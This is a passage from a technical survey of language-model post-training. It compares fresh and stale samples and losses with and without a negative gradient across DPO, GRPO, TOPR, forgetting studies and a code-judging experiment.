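| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
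| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, $s=1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Refreshing the generator occasionally gave nearly all the benefit of fresh samples. On mathematics, samples up to 99 updates old worked as well as fresh ones, within the margin of error. In the instruction runs, training was too unstable when the generator was refreshed every 100 updates ($s=100$), so Lanchantin and colleagues tested only $s=5$ and $s=10$. Those runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates took about three passes through the full set.

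The reference policy confounds the mathematics comparison because it moved with the generator in the online and semi-online runs but stayed fixed in the offline run. When the reference was kept fixed in the online run, responses became extremely short and reward fell. The gain of about five points on Math500 therefore combines the effects of newer samples and a moving reference. In the instruction runs, the reference stayed fixed, and the gap between offline and online was much larger.

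Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding a term that only raises the winner's probability. Other groups had used this term to stop that probability from falling under DPO. It made no difference to the online or semi-online runs, where the winners' probability hadn't fallen much without it.

They ran GRPO only on fresh samples, so their results can't show which of the two losses tolerates staleness better. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) partly fills that gap by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO while the generator kept the same weights for ten iterations. Accuracy on the Math-500 test rose from 83% to 87% with or without the delay. Because the gain was small, any harm from staleness would have been hard to see.

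### Five fresh rounds against five passes

Developers can also generate a whole dataset at a time. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared two training schedules on TL;DR with the same amount of DPO training. In both arms, a Pythia policy first wrote two summaries for every prompt, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one. (The paper lists the policy at 1.4 billion parameters but links to a 1-billion-parameter model.) One arm then made five passes over these pairs. The other trained for five rounds of one pass each, generating new pairs with the updated policy between rounds.

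The loss, batch size and reward model were the same in both arms. The policy trained on fresh pairs kept improving in reward and in win rate as judged by a separate model. The policy trained on stored pairs stopped improving after about one pass and then got slightly worse. These results are averages over five runs, shown only as curves.

The fresh arm was trained on five times as many different pairs and five times as many labels, so the test can't separate the effect of the samples' age from the effect of their variety. A third arm, trained on new pairs drawn from the starting policy in every round, could separate them. The fresh arm wasn't strictly on-policy either, because the policy kept changing while each round's pairs were used for a full pass through the prompts.

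Kim and colleagues explain the advantage through coverage, a measure of how much a sampling policy reveals about the target policy. Let $C$ be the cost of poor coverage at the start, $R$ a bound on how far away the target can lie, and $\varepsilon$ the error allowed. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

$$n_{\text{stored}} \sim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{fresh}} \sim \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

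With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 100,000 stored samples compared with about 3,900 fresh ones. Fewer fresh samples are needed because each round improves the policy, which makes the next round's samples more informative. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, and the figure for stored samples is a worst case. The proof also assumes that labels on new responses reflect the true preferences, so it doesn't explain why fresh samples help when the labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs.

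A second experiment compared several losses using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat. DPO won 45.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons after three rounds with fresh samples and 41.3% after three passes over stored pairs, a gap of 4.2 points. The gap was 7.5 points for preference distillation, which replaces each label with the reward model's estimated probability. It was 9.1 points after five rounds for REBEL, which uses a squared loss to fit the margin between two responses to their difference in reward. All three losses train on both responses in a pair, yet REBEL's gap was more than twice DPO's. The number of rounds and other settings also differed, so the loss is only one possible reason.

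### Changing the loss to suit stored samples

If the harm from staleness comes partly from the loss, a different loss might make old samples usable. The standard correction multiplies each response's update by $\pi/\mu$, the probability ratio that PPO and GRPO use, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the policy that generated the response. This ratio can become extreme for long responses. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely than before, the whole response is about 130 times more likely. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a few responses with very large ratios dominate the updates in REINFORCE and GRPO. If one response in a batch of ten has a weight of 10 and the rest have 0.1, the batch is equivalent to about 1.2 equally weighted samples. They reduced the learning rate when this effective sample size fell and chose a baseline that reduces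 noise, which kept training stable with samples 128 steps old.

Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), by Le Roux and colleagues, applies the ratio only to wrong answers. It gives correct answers their full weight and multiplies the push on wrong ones by $\min(\pi/\mu, 1)$. If a wrong answer makes up 30% of the stored samples but its probability has fallen to 0.001, the factor of $0.001/0.3$ reduces the average push on it from about 0.3 to about 0.001, the same as with fresh samples.

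*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (TOPR) tests training on stale samples with Llama 3 8B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems, and each method made one pass over those solutions. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were invalid. PPO made little progress because its clipping soon switched off most of the updates. DPO did better than both, and TOPR did best.

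To test the negative gradient, Le Roux and colleagues deleted all the wrong solutions and trained on the rest. Training remained stable, but final accuracy was substantially lower. This experiment nearly isolates the negative gradient, which comparing DPO with Pref-FT does not, because the correct answers keep the same weight and only the push on wrong ones is removed. However, the positive-only run had about a third fewer examples, and so fewer updates.

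A further experiment avoids that problem by changing the balance through the baseline. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline $c$ changes the effective share of correct answers from $p$ to

$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)c}.$$

For example, a baseline of 0.8 makes a dataset with 50% correct answers behave as if only 10% were correct. Accuracy peaked when this effective share was 10–20%, whether the actual share was 10% or 50%, and dropped markedly when the effective share exceeded 50%. Accuracy on MATH, a harder set of problems, peaked in the same range.

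At a share of 10%, the total push on wrong answers starts out nine times as strong as the pull on correct ones. Huo and colleagues found no stable equilibrium when this ratio is above 1 and the weights stay constant. The taper makes such a strong negative gradient usable by weakening the push as wrong answers become unlikely.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) makes two changes to existing losses. Every $k$ steps, it replaces the reference policy with the policy from one step earlier. It also clips each token's probability ratio between policy and reference to a range from 0.22 to 4.48 before computing the loss. The paper motivates these changes with a theory of how people misjudge probabilities, but its experiments test only whether the changes work.

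They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with DPO, GRPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. The online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline versions, whose training responses came from other models. With the moving reference and the clipping, the offline versions matched the online ones. The moving reference accounted for most of the improvement but was not enough without the clipping.

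This matters for other studies because the reference policy also moved in the online runs and stayed fixed in the ordinary offline ones. A difference in results that seems to come from fresh samples may partly come from the moving reference, and the same could be true of Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs. Under DPO, a reference one step behind keeps the gap $h$ close to zero, so the loss keeps pushing the policy at nearly full strength. The policy could then keep learning from stored pairs, but it would no longer be anchored to the starting model, which may be why frequent reference updates made training less stable.

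The stored responses still had to resemble what the starting model would write. Liu and colleagues sorted them by their probability under that model, and training on the least likely quarter gave significantly worse results. The typical probability of a token was between 36% and 70% in that quarter and above 70% in the rest. The stored responses that worked in Tang and colleagues' experiments were also close to the starting model's own.

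Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, generating new responses only every 64 steps. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse with these stale samples than with fresh ones. With their two changes, accuracy matched that of the run with fresh samples, at 59.3%. The reward collapsed when they changed the reference at every step, but intervals of 12 to 24 steps worked.

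### Old samples and shuffled samples

Tang and colleagues found that IPO needed its training data in roughly the original order, but Noukhovitch and colleagues found that online DPO was the most robust to stale samples. These results seem to conflict because both losses are contrastive. The experiments differ in three ways that could explain the discrepancy.

Tang and colleagues' shuffling displaced samples much further than raising $N$ did. At a given $N$, the average sample is $(N-1)/2$ updates old, which is 3% of the run at $N=16$, where the comparison of four losses stops, and 12% at $N=64$. The shuffling moved the average pair by a third of the run, and Tang and colleagues saw a visible drop only when they shuffled heavily. Updates may have differed in size between the two studies, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

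Shuffling also meant that half the pairs came from later versions of the policy, so they may have compared responses that it couldn't yet produce. Stale samples come only from earlier versions, so they compare responses that the policy recently produced and often still does. Noukhovitch and colleagues' policy also generated new responses at the start of every round, which gave it a chance to correct mistakes it had picked up from the previous batch.

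The losses also limit their updates differently. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's gradient with respect to the gap $h$ is still 76% of its initial size when $h$ reaches 5, and 54% when it reaches 10. If Tang and colleagues' IPO target was 5, as seems likely, IPO's gradient is zero at a gap of 5, and at 10 it is back to its initial size but reversed. A pair sampled early in training and used late may already have a gap beyond the target. IPO then shrinks the gap, partly undoing what the policy has learned, while DPO keeps widening it gently. REBEL also has a squared loss, and it too lost more than DPO when Kim and colleagues switched to stored pairs.

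PPO's clipping acts sooner, once a token's probability has moved about 20%, so old samples soon do little to change the policy. That fits both the slower progress in Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs and PPO's stall in Le Roux and colleagues' experiment. A comparison after a fixed number of steps favours a loss that keeps updating the policy, such as DPO, over one that stops early.

None of these studies ran IPO on increasingly old samples or replayed a DPO run in shuffled order. If shuffled DPO came close to online DPO, order probably mattered for IPO because of its fixed target. If shuffled DPO fell as far behind as shuffled IPO did, the more likely reason would be that shuffling puts some pairs before the policy can produce them.

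## Experiments on forgetting, where the negative gradient appeared not to matter

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers measure it by testing the model on old tasks after training on the new one. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare losses with and without a negative gradient. Both found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training, and both attribute this to its fresh samples, not its negative gradient. Their evidence is strong on fresh samples but weaker on the negative gradient, because when the samples are fresh, losses with and without a negative gradient update the model in the same direction on average.

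Most of these experiments use tasks with checkable answers instead of preference pairs. Correct answers replace winners and wrong answers replace losers, but the four cells are the same.

### Gain and drop

Chen and colleagues give each run two scores. If $\mathcal{A}(\pi,\mathcal{T})$ is the accuracy of policy $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{T}$, then the gain on the new task and the average drop on $M$ other tasks are

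$$\Delta_g = \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{end}},\mathcal{T}) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{start}},\mathcal{T}), \qquad \Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{start}},\mathcal{T}'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{end}},\mathcal{T}'_j)\big].$$

A small drop in accuracy on old tasks means little on its own, because a model that learned nothing new would show no drop either. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore train many models with different settings, plot accuracy on the new task against accuracy on old ones, and keep only the best trade-offs. This lets them compare how much two methods forget at the same accuracy on the new task. Chen and colleagues mostly report a single gain and a single drop for each method.

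A drop in a benchmark score can also exaggerate how much a model has forgotten. After supervised training on Countdown, a number puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero. The model may have kept its ability to chat but learned to treat every prompt as a puzzle. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for deeper changes by comparing models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training. Answering in the wrong format is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in forgetting between the two methods.

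### Four cells on one chemistry task

Shenfeld and colleagues filled the two-by-two table using Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct and a set of chemistry questions. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks that cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding.

| | Positive-only loss | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Stored samples | Supervised training on correct answers from GPT-4o | SimPO on the same correct answers, paired with wrong ones from an external model |
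| Fresh samples | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives each correct response a weight of 1 and each wrong one 0, so it trains the model only on its own correct answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy. None of the runs had a KL penalty.

GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, which both train on fresh samples from the model, had similar trade-offs between the new task and the old ones, while SimPO's trade-off resembled that of supervised training. At the same accuracy on chemistry, the two on-policy methods caused less forgetting and kept the model closer in KL to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the critical factor is on-policy data, not the presence of negative gradients.

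Unequal tuning can't explain the result, because it favoured the methods that lost. The listed settings allow up to 80 combinations for supervised training and SimPO but only 10 for reinforcement learning, and the best of 80 runs should look better than the best of 10. But the test covers one task and one small model, and the results appear only as fitted curves, so it is hard to tell how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

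The two fresh-sample methods should behave alike because of the baseline identity. *RL's Razor* makes the same point in its appendix about replacing rewards with advantages, which are rewards measured against a baseline. GRPO used groups of 64 responses, so including each response in its own group's average shrinks the expected update by only 1/64. The listed settings include Dr. GRPO, a variant that in its original version omits the division by the group's standard deviation. If these runs also omitted it, the two losses differed almost entirely in noise, which batches of 512 responses kept low.

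1–0 REINFORCE also makes wrong answers less likely, though only indirectly, by making correct ones more likely. The comparison therefore shows that a model can retain its old abilities without a separate term that makes wrong answers less likely, but it can't show whether the model would retain them if wrong answers didn't become less likely at all.

Only the two offline methods could have revealed an effect of the negative gradient on the expected direction of training, and they differ in more than that gradient. The paper gives the SimPO loss as

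$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta - 1), \qquad \Delta = \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

Both responses in a pair therefore have a weight of $\sigma(1-\Delta)$, whereas supervised training gives the correct answer a constant weight of 1. The weight is 0.73 at $\Delta=0$ but below 0.02 at $\Delta=5$. For two 200-token responses, a gap of 5 is an average difference in probability of about 2.5% per token. Unlike the original SimPO, this formula doesn't average over tokens. If the code followed the formula, many pairs may have had almost no effect on training just because the wrong answer was longer.

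Shenfeld and colleagues chose SimPO because a plain push-down term made training unstable. That instability is itself an effect of the negative gradient on stored samples, as the earlier analysis of unit-weight pairs leads us to expect. It does not appear in the four-cell result because SimPO limits the push-down term.

Another problem is that the wrong answers came from an external model. If Qwen would rarely have written them, lowering their probability does little to change the responses it does write. Tang and colleagues found that stored pairs helped only when at least one response in the pair was close to the starting policy's own output. Stored wrong answers from Qwen itself would have made a stronger test.

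Both offline methods also imitated GPT-4o's correct answers, so they may have forgotten for the same reason, regardless of how SimPO used the wrong ones. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows how imitation can cause forgetting in a simple classifier with several equally correct ways to express each answer. Supervised training fits the style of the examples as well as their meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks, even if every example is correct. Exact policy gradients avoid this when the classifier starts with no preference among styles. In the chemistry experiment, the fresh samples were in Qwen's style and the stored ones were in GPT-4o's, so the comparison between them also varied style.

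### Similar forgetting, very different learning

Chen and colleagues tested more tasks and models. They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval, which tests instruction following, MMLU, which tests general knowledge, or Countdown. They measured forgetting on a mathematics test, two safety tests, and the two tasks the model hadn't trained on. Supervised training used correct answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the gain and then the drop, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

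| Model | New task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

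The paper doesn't print the REINFORCE loss, but it says that correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and that REINFORCE has no advantage estimator. Wrong responses should therefore have had zero weight, which would make this the same positive-only method as 1–0 REINFORCE. If the run kept GRPO's KL penalty, the penalty could still have lowered the probability of some responses.

The clearest comparison is Qwen on Countdown. REINFORCE raised its score by 11.9 points without any forgetting, while supervised training raised it by a similar 10.4 points but lowered its performance on the other tasks by 29.2. A negative gradient is therefore not necessary for a model to learn without forgetting.

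Chen and colleagues say that REINFORCE forgets about as little as GRPO, but on IFEval it forgot more for both models. With REINFORCE, Qwen gained 5.7 points and lost 2.9, which is more loss per point gained than with supervised training. With GRPO, it gained three times as much and lost almost nothing.

The two losses led to similar amounts of forgetting, but they differed greatly in how much the models learned. Averaged over all six combinations of model and task, GRPO gained 24.7 points and REINFORCE 9.7. For Llama on Countdown, GRPO gained 60.4 points and REINFORCE 7.5, and neither caused forgetting. Low forgetting was easier to achieve with REINFORCE because some of its models learned so little.

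The gap in learning doesn't come from the expected direction of the update. Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $s$, and let $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Leaving out the KL penalty and any length normalisation, the baseline identity gives

$$\frac{\text{expected GRPO update}}{\text{expected REINFORCE update}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma]/\hat\sigma^2_{\infty}}{1}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\infty} = s(1-s).$$

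With the paper's groups of five, this ratio stays between about 1.5 and 2 at every success rate. GRPO's average step is therefore longer by nearly the same factor on easy and hard prompts, and the AdamW optimiser removes most of the effect of a constant factor in step length.

Noise is a more likely cause. If a model solves a prompt 90% of the time, it gets all five responses right in 59% of groups. REINFORCE then trains on all five, which changes nothing on average but moves the model at random. GRPO gets no reward gradient from such a group. This random movement could slow learning and damage old abilities, which fits the IFEval results. But the paper lists one learning rate for both large models, so REINFORCE might also have done better with its own tuning. If both runs had the same KL penalty, the penalty would have held REINFORCE back more, because REINFORCE's reward gradient was smaller.

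### Three sources of answers under one loss

Chen and colleagues' best evidence on the effect of sample source comes from comparing three methods of supervised training on correct answers. Ordinary supervised training used answers from Llama 3.3 70B. In Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt and was then trained on the correct ones. In Iterative-SFT, the current model wrote new responses at the start of every epoch. Chen and colleagues ran all three methods on IFEval and MMLU with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

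Iterative-SFT was at least about as accurate on the new task as ordinary supervised training, and it caused little or no forgetting. The other two methods caused severe forgetting. The loss had no negative gradient in any of these runs, so changing the samples was enough to remove most of the forgetting.

Self-SFT trained the model on its own answers, and the model still forgot, so the difference between Qwen's style and another model's can't explain the forgetting. At the first update, Self-SFT is the same method as 1–0 REINFORCE, because the responses come from the current model. The forgetting must therefore come from later updates, when the model is still training on answers from an earlier version of itself.

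Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT also differ in how often they repeat answers, not only in the age of those answers. Self-SFT uses the same answers in every epoch, at most five per prompt, so the model can start to memorise them, whereas Iterative-SFT replaces them. Sampling new answers from the starting model in each epoch would show how much of the forgetting comes from repetition.

The samples in Iterative-SFT were far from strictly fresh. IFEval has 13,000 training prompts, so if each round used all five answers to every prompt in batches of 128, it would take about 500 updates. That is much longer than the intervals in the staleness experiments with PPO and online DPO, although those experiments measured performance on the training task rather than forgetting.

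Chen and colleagues also saved the responses from a GRPO run and trained a new model on them with supervised learning. It learned slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. As with Tang and colleagues' shuffled replay under Best-of-2, training with a positive-only loss could work well on data saved from an online run.

### Reward variance as a rival explanation

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the variance of the reward rather than to fresh samples. It argues that this variance controls how much an update disturbs old knowledge. Its critics disagree about what the paper claims. Shenfeld and colleagues say it credits learning from negative examples, while Chen and colleagues say it credits a particular advantage estimator.

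Lai and colleagues define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(g) = g^\top F g,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the model's predictions on old tasks. With the average reward as the baseline, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\big] \approx \mathrm{Var}[r]\;\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}}).$$

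If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most one quarter, so a reinforcement-learning update should carry at most a quarter of the risk. The derivation assumes that a response's effect on old tasks is unrelated to the size of its advantage, and that the model's own responses affect those tasks about as much as the reference answer does.

The paper says that high variance makes updates on uncertain prompts gentler, but the formula has the opposite effect, because higher variance means higher risk. A prompt the model solves half the time has a factor of 0.25, while one it solves 95% of the time has a factor of about 0.05.

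The formula also doesn't describe GRPO, the method used in most of the paper's analysis. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its average squared advantage is 1 whenever the rewards in a group differ, and the variance factor disappears. In the paper's experiments, RLOO, which doesn't do this division, caused about as much forgetting as GRPO.

Those experiments trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best on each task by an average of 10.4 points with supervised training, compared with 2.1 with RLOO, 2.3 with GRPO and 3.8 with ReMax, which uses the reward of the model's most likely response as a baseline. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO hardly changed final accuracy, though training became unstable and needed restarts. Chen and colleagues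 also found that the penalty made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval.

All three reinforcement-learning methods had both fresh samples and a negative gradient, and supervised training had neither, so the comparison can't separate the two features. Lai and colleagues ran no experiment with the negative gradient removed. They also used a learning rate ten times higher for supervised training. In Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also made the model learn the new task less well, so the different rates may have widened the gap in forgetting.

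Lai and colleagues' derivation gives the baseline a role in forgetting, although they don't name negative examples as the cause. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model solves a prompt a fraction $s$ of the time, subtracting the average reward gives a factor of $s(1-s)$, while without a baseline the factor is $s$. For a prompt the model solves 90% of the time, the factor is 0.09 with the baseline and 0.9 without it. For one it solves 10% of the time, the values are 0.09 and 0.1. Removing the negative gradient should therefore cause more forgetting on prompts the model already solves, for the same reason that it adds noise.

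The results only partly match this prediction. REINFORCE forgot more than GRPO on IFEval, but not on MMLU or Countdown, and Shenfeld and colleagues' two fresh-sample methods forgot roughly the same amount. This is evidence against the negative gradient as the main reason that reinforcement learning forgets less, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from reduced noise. It also doesn't fully test the variance account, because REINFORCE without a baseline still scales each prompt's risk by its success rate.

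### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues explain forgetting by how far fine-tuning moves the model. They found that the KL divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, measured on the new task, predicts how much performance the model loses on old tasks. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language-model experiments.

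In the image task, a small network was trained to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, odd or even. Its old task was to recognise clothing. Because many answers are correct, the researchers could compute the set of training labels that required the least movement from the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than GRPO did, and supervised training on the outputs of a GRPO-trained network matched GRPO. Neither fresh samples nor a negative gradient was necessary in this task, provided that the stored labels were close to what the network already produced.

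They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting one in KL divergence. Suppose a model gives correct answers 50% of the time, including one particular answer 5% of the time. A policy that gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, has $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = -\log 0.5$, or about 0.7. A policy that always gives that one answer has a KL divergence of $-\log 0.05$, or about 3. Supervised training can lead to the second policy if the examples all use that answer.

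However, the theorem doesn't directly explain the measured relationship, because it concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, while the best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$. The second is infinite for a policy that never gives a wrong answer that the starting model sometimes gave. The difference may matter little in practice, since both directions predicted forgetting well in the image task.

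Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting in their 1-billion-parameter Llama and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. That figure pools three tasks with very different KL values. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL of 70.6 in Llama without any forgetting, while Self-SFT on MMLU produced a KL of only 3.0 in Qwen but 14 points of forgetting. When calculated separately for each task from the paper's numbers, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both Countdown and MMLU. The results therefore support Shenfeld and colleagues' claim more strongly within each task than the pooled figure suggests.

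But most of that correlation comes from the large difference between GRPO and the two supervised methods. In four of the six comparisons between Self-SFT and ordinary supervised training, the method with the larger KL forgot less. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples, so some of these reversals may be noise. Still, KL is more reliable for distinguishing methods that forget a lot from those that forget little than for ranking the methods that forget a lot.

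Self-SFT also shows that the convergence theorem does not fully explain forgetting. On IFEval, Self-SFT moved Llama by 52.4 and Qwen by 25.0, compared with 2.6 and 1.5 for GRPO. It should have forgotten very little, because with unlimited samples, imitating the starting model's correct answers leads to the same nearest correct policy that the theorem gives for reinforcement learning. A model that went from 50% to 90% correct only by reweighting its existing answers would have a $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ of about 0.5. Most of Self-SFT's movement was therefore probably unnecessary for the task, and repeated training on a few answers is a plausible cause.

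Chen and colleagues base their explanation on the distinction between mode-covering and mode-seeking training. Reinforcement learning might forget more because a mode-seeking policy can stop producing good responses. This happened in a simulation where the policy was a single bell curve. For the same gain on the new task, mode-seeking training lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old task, while mode-covering training lost 0.64. When the policy had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, mode-seeking training moved the second and left the first almost unchanged, while mode-covering training lost 0.12 of the old overlap. The advantage of mode-seeking training shrank when the new task was further from the second curve's starting point.

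Distance may also limit how much fresh samples help in practice. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* used jigsaw puzzles, chosen because they were absent from existing pretraining data, and found that reinforcement learning preserved old knowledge but taught the new task more slowly than supervised training. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a newer and more varied set of image-based problems and found that standard reinforcement learning did cause forgetting.

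None of these studies measured forgetting in a model trained on its own stored answers with a controlled term that lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Le Roux and colleagues' tapered loss would make this experiment possible because it stayed stable on such answers. One model could be trained with the wrong answers and another without them, and both could then be tested on old tasks at equal accuracy on the new one. This comparison would show whether the negative gradient affects forgetting when the expected-gradient identity no longer applies.

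## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

A checker is a program that marks a response right or wrong, for example by comparing its final answer with a known one. Experiments that use checkers avoid the errors of a learned reward model, which are a confound in the preference experiments. One experiment tests on-policy and off-policy sampling, each with and without a negative gradient, at three model sizes. Others vary only the loss or only the source of the samples.

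### What a checker removes and what it changes

A checker applies the same rule to every response, however far the policy has moved, unlike the learned model that Tang, Guo and colleagues used to label fresh samples in 2024. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* that this also removes the main reason for a KL penalty.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, point out that checkable answers also let experimenters cleanly separate positive updates from negative ones. RLHF systems often subtract the batch average from each score, so the same response can count as good in a weak batch and bad in a strong one. With a checker, subtracting the average never turns a right answer into a negative example.

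These results may not carry over to human preferences. The losing response in a preference pair may be a good one that was compared with a better one, and lowering its probability can do harm that a test with wrong answers wouldn't reveal. If the model already solves a problem fairly often, the probability taken from wrong answers is also likely to move to right ones, but an open-ended request has no fixed set of right answers for it to move to.

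Checkers also produce many ties. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular reasoning datasets. For more than half of the problems, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which leaves GRPO with no reward gradient. Reward models give continuous scores, so exact ties are rare. How a method handles ties can therefore decide a comparison on mathematics but hardly matter in one on preferences.

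### All four cells at three model sizes

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to judge code without running it. The model reads a programming problem and two to five candidate solutions, exactly one of which passes every test, then reasons about them and picks one. Under GRPO, a right choice earned +1, a wrong choice 0, and a response in the wrong format −1.

They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and gave every method 781 updates. GRPO has both fresh samples and a negative gradient, and the other methods each lack at least part of that combination:

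- RAFT samples 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and imitates correct ones.
- DPO-Think runs DPO on stored pairs of right and wrong responses.
- Supervised training imitates the right responses from the same stored collection.
- Batch-online GRPO takes four updates on each batch, so its samples are up to three updates old.

The table gives the percentage of right choices, averaged over four test sets. Random guessing would score 32.1.

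| Method | Samples | Negative gradient | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Stored | No | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| DPO-Think | Stored | Yes | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| RAFT | Fresh | No | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| Batch-online GRPO | Slightly stale | Yes | 39.0 | 55.5 | 75.3 |
| GRPO | Fresh | Yes | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

Leaving out the batch-online run, the four corners give the gain from each feature and the interaction between them, in percentage points:

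| Gain | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples, positive-only loss (RAFT over supervised) | 13.6 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| Fresh samples, negative gradient (GRPO over DPO-Think) | 23.3 | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Negative gradient, stored samples (DPO-Think over supervised) | 2.4 | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| Negative gradient, fresh samples (GRPO over RAFT) | 12.1 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| Interaction | +9.7 | −3.7 | −2.0 |

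Fresh samples mattered less as the models grew, under either kind of loss. The first row measures this more cleanly because RAFT and supervised training both imitate right answers, whereas GRPO and DPO-Think are quite different losses. The gain from negatives on fresh samples stayed at 12 to 13 points across model sizes.

The interaction changes sign with model size. In the smallest model, each feature increased the gain from the other, while in the two larger models the gains overlapped slightly. At 14B, sampling error in the evaluation alone gives the interaction a margin of error of about one point. The error from variation between training runs is unknown, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues lacked the budget to repeat the runs with other random seeds.

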